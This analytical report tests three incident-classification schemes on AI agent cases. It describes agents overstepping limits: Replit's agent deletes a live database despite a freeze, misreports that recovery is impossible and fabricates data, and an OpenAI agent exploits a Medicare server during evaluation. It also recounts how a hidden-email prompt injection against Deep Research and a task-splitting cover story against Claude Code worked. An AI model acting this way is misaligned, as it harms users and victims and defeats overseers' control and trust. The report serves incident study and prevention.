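In July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin, who runs the community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs software from requests in plain language. On July 18, Lemkin reported that the agent had deleted his live database during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in the live system should change. The database held information on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

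The agent then wrote that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin still tried a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier version, and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. The agent had also produced fake reports and a database of 4,000 fictional people.

Almost all of this comes from Lemkin's own posts. AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* (2025), a copy of an article from the technology site The Register, says only that the messages he published "appear to be" from Replit. It is also unclear how much data was permanently lost. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* mentions significant data loss, which is hard to reconcile with a successful rollback.

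Lemkin concluded that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, and wrote that the agent broke another one within seconds of his posting that complaint. The freeze was therefore a request in the agent's input that the surrounding software didn't enforce. Lemkin also objected that Replit didn't cleanly separate test versions of an application from the live one.

The language model that labels cases for the AI Incident Database coded this incident's Entity as AI, its Intent as Unintentional and its Timing as Post-deployment. All three labels are reasonable, but only the Timing label is hard to dispute. A coder could choose Other for Entity under that label's newer definition, which includes human-AI interaction, because the loss required both the agent's command and a product that did not block it.

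Classifying the database deletion as Intentional would be defensible if the agent's input made clear that the database was live. Deleting a live database is itself a loss, so the loss would have been an expected outcome. The accounts agent, by contrast, could pay the wrong account without expecting a loss.

The agent did send Lemkin something like a confession, admitting "a catastrophic error of judgement" in one message and, in another that Wang and colleagues quote, acknowledging that it had deleted the database without permission. These messages are weak evidence of what the agent considered before the deletion, because the model generated them afterward in reply to an angry customer, and the agent was also wrong about the rollback.

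The database page separately lists who allegedly developed and deployed the system. The list includes Replit, so readers can see which company to contact, but it also includes the software itself, as "Replit AI agent" and "LLM-integrated code assistant".

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds. The company's customers lost reservations and records. The source is *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The monitor collects and classifies news reports automatically, and an AI wrote its explanation of why the case counts as an incident. That explanation attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision" and mentions no person who contributed.

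This account is much thinner than Lemkin's, but incident databases contain many entries like it. A coder with only that explanation would choose the same three values as for Replit. But Lemkin, unlike PocketOS, had an earlier version to return to, and that difference matters most to the next customer. An agent can usually delete only what its credentials allow, so somebody had probably left PocketOS's backups accessible to the agent that worked on its database. Separate credentials for the backups would be an obvious precaution. Watching the agent more closely would have helped less, since few people could notice and stop a deletion in nine seconds.

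### A flaw without a known victim

In September 2025, researchers at the security company Radware described a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that reads through many sources to answer a question. Hidden text in an email could make the agent send a user's Gmail data to an attacker without the user clicking anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw after the researchers disclosed it. Nobody has confirmed that an attacker used it, according to OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025).

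The OECD's monitor nevertheless labels the case an AI incident, on the grounds that a malfunction led directly to "a significant potential harm". That is a loose use of "incident", since this flaw, like EchoLeak, is only a demonstrated weakness. The comparison includes it because databases accept such cases and someone then has to classify them.

The entry supports two opposite classifications. It calls the flaw a malfunction, which suggests AI and Unintentional, but it also describes attackers extracting data, which suggests Human and Intentional. The table below uses Human and Intentional because the harm would occur only if someone stole the data. Both codes have a question mark because the attacker is hypothetical.

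The case fits easily into Ezell and colleagues' scheme, because one of their examples is a prompt injection that leaks private data. It is harder to code in the link-by-link record. The record has a useful entry for OpenAI, which built and ran the agent, controlled how it treated incoming text, and could repair it. But the field for whether a party could have stopped the harm makes no sense when no harm occurred. A coder would have to fill it in for a hypothetical harm and invent some of the details.

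### An espionage campaign with approval points

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organizations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic investigated the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organizations.

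The attackers had written a control program that broke each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to several instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also claimed to work for real cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials, and which data to take.

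Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude found and exploited a weakness over one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The person therefore accounted for at most about 14% of the total time (10 of 70 minutes).

Human is the better value for Entity, although a coder who assigned it by share of the work would choose AI. The attackers selected the victims, invented the cover story and could have halted the attack at each approval point. Unlike the wholesale firm's clerk, they knew what they were approving. Intent and Timing are just as clear, so this is the only one of the five incidents without a question mark.

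The code also suggests some of the right remedies, such as banning accounts and detecting misuse earlier. But it leaves out the method, which a developer would need to know. Each request would look like an ordinary security task if a filter examined it alone, so the developer has to look for patterns across many requests, like the sustained activity that eventually exposed the group.

Ezell and colleagues' scheme can classify the attackers' method, but it oddly groups together causes that different parties control. It counts the program around the model as a system factor. In most cases the operator wrote that program for an honest purpose, but here the attackers wrote it. "System factor" therefore covers both the attackers' software and Anthropic's training, which left Claude open to the cover story.

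Claude's mistakes are even harder to classify. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up data, including credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. These errors hindered the attackers, although a cognitive error normally helps cause harm. None of the three schemes has a field for a fault that protected the victims. A developer would still want to know about it, because a model that makes fewer such mistakes would be more useful to future attackers.

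Some of this account rests on Anthropic's word, because its report doesn't name the targets or give the evidence linking the group to the Chinese state. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so the report doesn't cover what the attackers did with other software or with the stolen data afterward.

### A break-in at a Medicare portal

Early on June 19, 2026, an agent inside OpenAI was working on a task about medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent found that the portal's server would carry out instructions sent through its public reporting interface without requiring an account or password.

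Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent retrieved public and non-public data. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or credentials, or had deleted anything. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

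The accounts differ on what happened before the break-in. Information Age describes a failed attempt to reach the health institute's non-public data. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered that activity consistent with public access and decided it didn't need to disclose it. The article also reports that OpenAI's models affected a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria.

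OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the events "during internal training and evaluation". The Timing category is therefore Pre-deployment, unlike in the other four cases. A coder who had seen only a headline about an agent hacking Medicare would probably have chosen Post-deployment.

As in other incidents, the Entity classification is doubtful because both the agent and OpenAI contributed. The agent chose to exploit the server, but OpenAI ran it with live internet access and without the safeguards typical of its public models. OpenAI has since blocked that access in these research environments and gives agents stored copies of web pages instead.

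Intent is unclear because the agent apparently broke in to find data. In its apology, OpenAI promises to help governments deal with AI cyber behavior, "whether malicious or unintentional", but neither word fits the agent's conduct well. Nothing suggests that it wanted to hurt Services Australia, but an agent doesn't send instructions to a server and then read its files by accident. Its reasoning might show whether it recognized that it had no permission, but the passages that Information Age quotes from OpenAI's notice describe only what the agent did.

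The link-by-link record has its own problem with Services Australia. Its rule for listing omissions is stricter than its rule for listing acts, so whether the agency, the victim here, appears in the record at all would depend on how a coder words the portal's weakness. The coder should list the weakness if it is worded as an act (the agency "ran a server that carried out strangers' instructions"), but might have to leave it out if it is worded as an omission (the agency "failed to secure its server").

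Much of the anger in Australia was about the delay in notifying the government. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10, 83 days after the break-in, at an address for security tips from the public. The agency's staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI said it had wanted to give the government a full account, and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

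None of these delays caused the break-in, so none of the three schemes would include them. But the weakness apparently stayed open for those 83 days, and anyone else could have found it. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* has sections on reporting obligations, escalation and information sharing between agencies. A database that recorded only the causes of the break-in would be of little use for writing those sections.

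### The control: an ordinary deepfake fraud

The man who faked a video of a finance director is much easier to code: Human, Intentional and Post-deployment, with no question marks.

About a fifth of the labeled incidents in the AI Incident Database's *MIT* classification (193 of 988) are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, the same general kind of case as the faked video. That group also includes blackmail and plagiarism, so not all of its cases are as simple. Still, a scheme that can code a large group of cases quickly and consistently is useful.

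For the same fraud, the link-by-link record would need entries for the fraudster, the company behind the generator, the employee who sent the money and her employer. At seven fields each, that makes 28 fields instead of three values. The extra work would reveal one fact useful to other companies: whether the employer's rules required a second person to confirm such a payment. An insurer might want that for every case, but someone counting frauds by year would not.

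Incidents involving chatbots can also be hard to classify. In 2025, a New South Wales state agency disclosed a data breach that involved ChatGPT and affected applicants to a housing program. The agency responded with new guidance restricting the use of unauthorized AI platforms, which suggests that somebody had exposed the data by using ChatGPT at work. The natural code is Human, Unintentional and Post-deployment. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1228* lists OpenAI and ChatGPT as the alleged developers and deployers, and lists the state government only among those harmed, even though its agency could change the rules on AI use and did so.

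### The codings side by side

The table shortens the entries in the link-by-link record to what each party did and whether it could have prevented the harm.

| Case | Causal Taxonomy | System, contextual and cognitive causes | Link-by-link record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | AI?, Unintentional?, Post-deployment (the AI Incident Database chose the same values) | System: software that could not enforce a freeze. Contextual: a live database within the agent's reach. Cognitive: acting against an instruction | Replit controlled the agent's access and could have blocked the deletion. Lemkin ordered a freeze but could not enforce it. The agent deleted the data; what it took into account is unknown |
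| Deep Research, September 2025 | Human?, Intentional?, Post-deployment | System: weak screening of incoming text. Contextual: hidden text in an email, access to Gmail. Cognitive: treating the text as an instruction | OpenAI could repair the agent and did. The user gave it access to Gmail. The attacker is hypothetical. The agent would have switched from the user's goal to the attacker's |
| Espionage, September 2025 | Human, Intentional, Post-deployment | System: training that let a cover story work, the attackers' control program. Contextual: false identities, tasks that looked harmless. Cognitive: misunderstanding the purpose | The attackers chose targets and approved each escalation. Anthropic could detect and ban them, and did so after some intrusions. Claude did most of the technical work under a false description of its purpose. The targets' part is unknown |
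| PocketOS, April 2026 | AI?, Unintentional?, Post-deployment | System: unknown. Contextual: backups within the agent's reach. Cognitive: an error of unknown kind | The agent deleted the database and backups. Somebody probably gave it access to both; who, why and with what authority are unknown |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | AI?, Unintentional?, Pre-deployment | System: missing safeguards. Contextual: live internet access, a vulnerable server. Cognitive: using a security hole to pursue a research task | OpenAI set the task and could have cut off the internet. Services Australia ran the server and could have repaired it, had it known. The agent broke in; its reasoning is unknown |
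| Control: faked video | Human, Intentional, Post-deployment | System: a generator without an effective safeguard. Contextual: the fraudster's request. Cognitive: none | The fraudster ordered the video. The generator's maker could have refused it. The employee sent the money. The employer's part depends on its payment rules |

The five incidents have 15 values under the Causal Taxonomy. Eight of those values have a question mark, all under Entity or Intent.

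### Scores on the four tests

The tests are whether a scheme gives one defensible answer, whether coders agree, whether the record keeps the facts needed for prevention, and whether it identifies someone who can act. Each cell shows how many of the five incidents passed.

| Test | Causal Taxonomy | System, contextual and cognitive causes | Link-by-link record |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 4 | 3 |
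| Agreement between coders | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Facts for prevention | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Someone able to act | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The Causal Taxonomy gives a single answer for only one of the five incidents, the espionage campaign. Ezell and colleagues' scheme does better because it doesn't force a choice between causes. It fails for Replit, where the missing freeze could be a system factor (part of the program around the model) or a contextual factor (a matter of the agent's permissions). The link-by-link record fails for Deep Research, where there was no harm to refer to, and for Medicare, where coders could disagree about whether to list Services Australia.

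Only one coder classified the incidents, so agreement between coders can't be measured. The codes for Replit match those in the AI Incident Database, but the coder knew the database's codes before starting, so the match is weak evidence of agreement.

As a rough illustration, two coders who always agreed on the seven clear values and agreed half the time on the eight doubtful ones would match on an average of 11 of the 15 values, or 73%. Without Timing, the figure drops to 60%, because only two of the remaining ten values are clear.

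The schemes differ most on prevention, but this is also the least fair comparison in the table. The newer schemes keep the useful facts mainly because coders write sentences in them, and any scheme with space for notes could do the same. The Causal Taxonomy's three values would probably pass this test in most of the five cases if they came with a short description of what had failed. The newer schemes do prompt coders to look for permissions and safeguards, which a blank space for notes would not. A trial with several coders could test whether that prompt changes what they write down.

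The newer link-by-link record identifies someone able to act in every case except PocketOS. Ezell and colleagues' scheme has no field for parties, but it still leads to one when a single company built or ran the relevant parts, as Replit and OpenAI did. It fails for the espionage campaign because the system factors in that case belong to both Anthropic and the attackers. The link-by-link record therefore does better here in only one incident, which is too little to justify all its extra fields.

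The Causal Taxonomy gives one answer in the control case, and coders would very probably agree on it, but the taxonomy fails the other two tests even here. "Human" and "Intentional" describe the fraudster correctly but don't point to the company behind the generator or to the employer, either of which could make the next fraud harder. Both newer schemes pass the three tests that one coder can score, although Ezell and colleagues designed theirs for agents and its heading for cognitive errors stays empty.

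### Where the link-by-link record fails

PocketOS is the clearest failure. The record should have an entry for whoever gave the agent access to the backups. A coder who had only the OECD's explanation could fill in just one of that entry's seven fields, the one on what the party did, and only by inference. The coder would have to mark the other six "unknown". Recording "unknown" is at least more honest than confidently recording "AI", because readers can see that a person is probably missing from the story. But it gives nobody a reason to act, and a database with thousands of such entries would be expensive to build and tedious to read.

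The espionage record looks complete because it has an entry for every important party, but every entry depends on Anthropic's account of logs that only Anthropic holds, and Anthropic is itself one of the parties. An outside investigator would be most useful for the field on what Anthropic could have known before mid-September, where a coder can only repeat what the company has published. The Medicare record depends on OpenAI in the same way. Services Australia could confirm that its server had a weakness, but it needed OpenAI to explain what the agent had been doing there.

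It would be worse if a company said nothing. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in because it reviewed old runs after the attack on Hugging Face. If it had not looked, or had not sent the email, Australians might have had no incident to classify. When the operator is unknown and nobody shares the logs, a victim could establish only that something had entered its server and read some files. The record would then have an entry only for the victim, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the victim was the main cause.

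Better reporting would fix some of this, but current reports are far from adequate. Wang and colleagues considered classifying agents by their approval requirements and the scope of their actions, but used two broad levels of autonomy because incident reports rarely documented those details consistently. They also compared incidents with "agent" in the title across two public databases. One had 20 and the other 16, and only six incidents appeared in both. A researcher who tested these schemes on one database would therefore miss many of the cases in the other.
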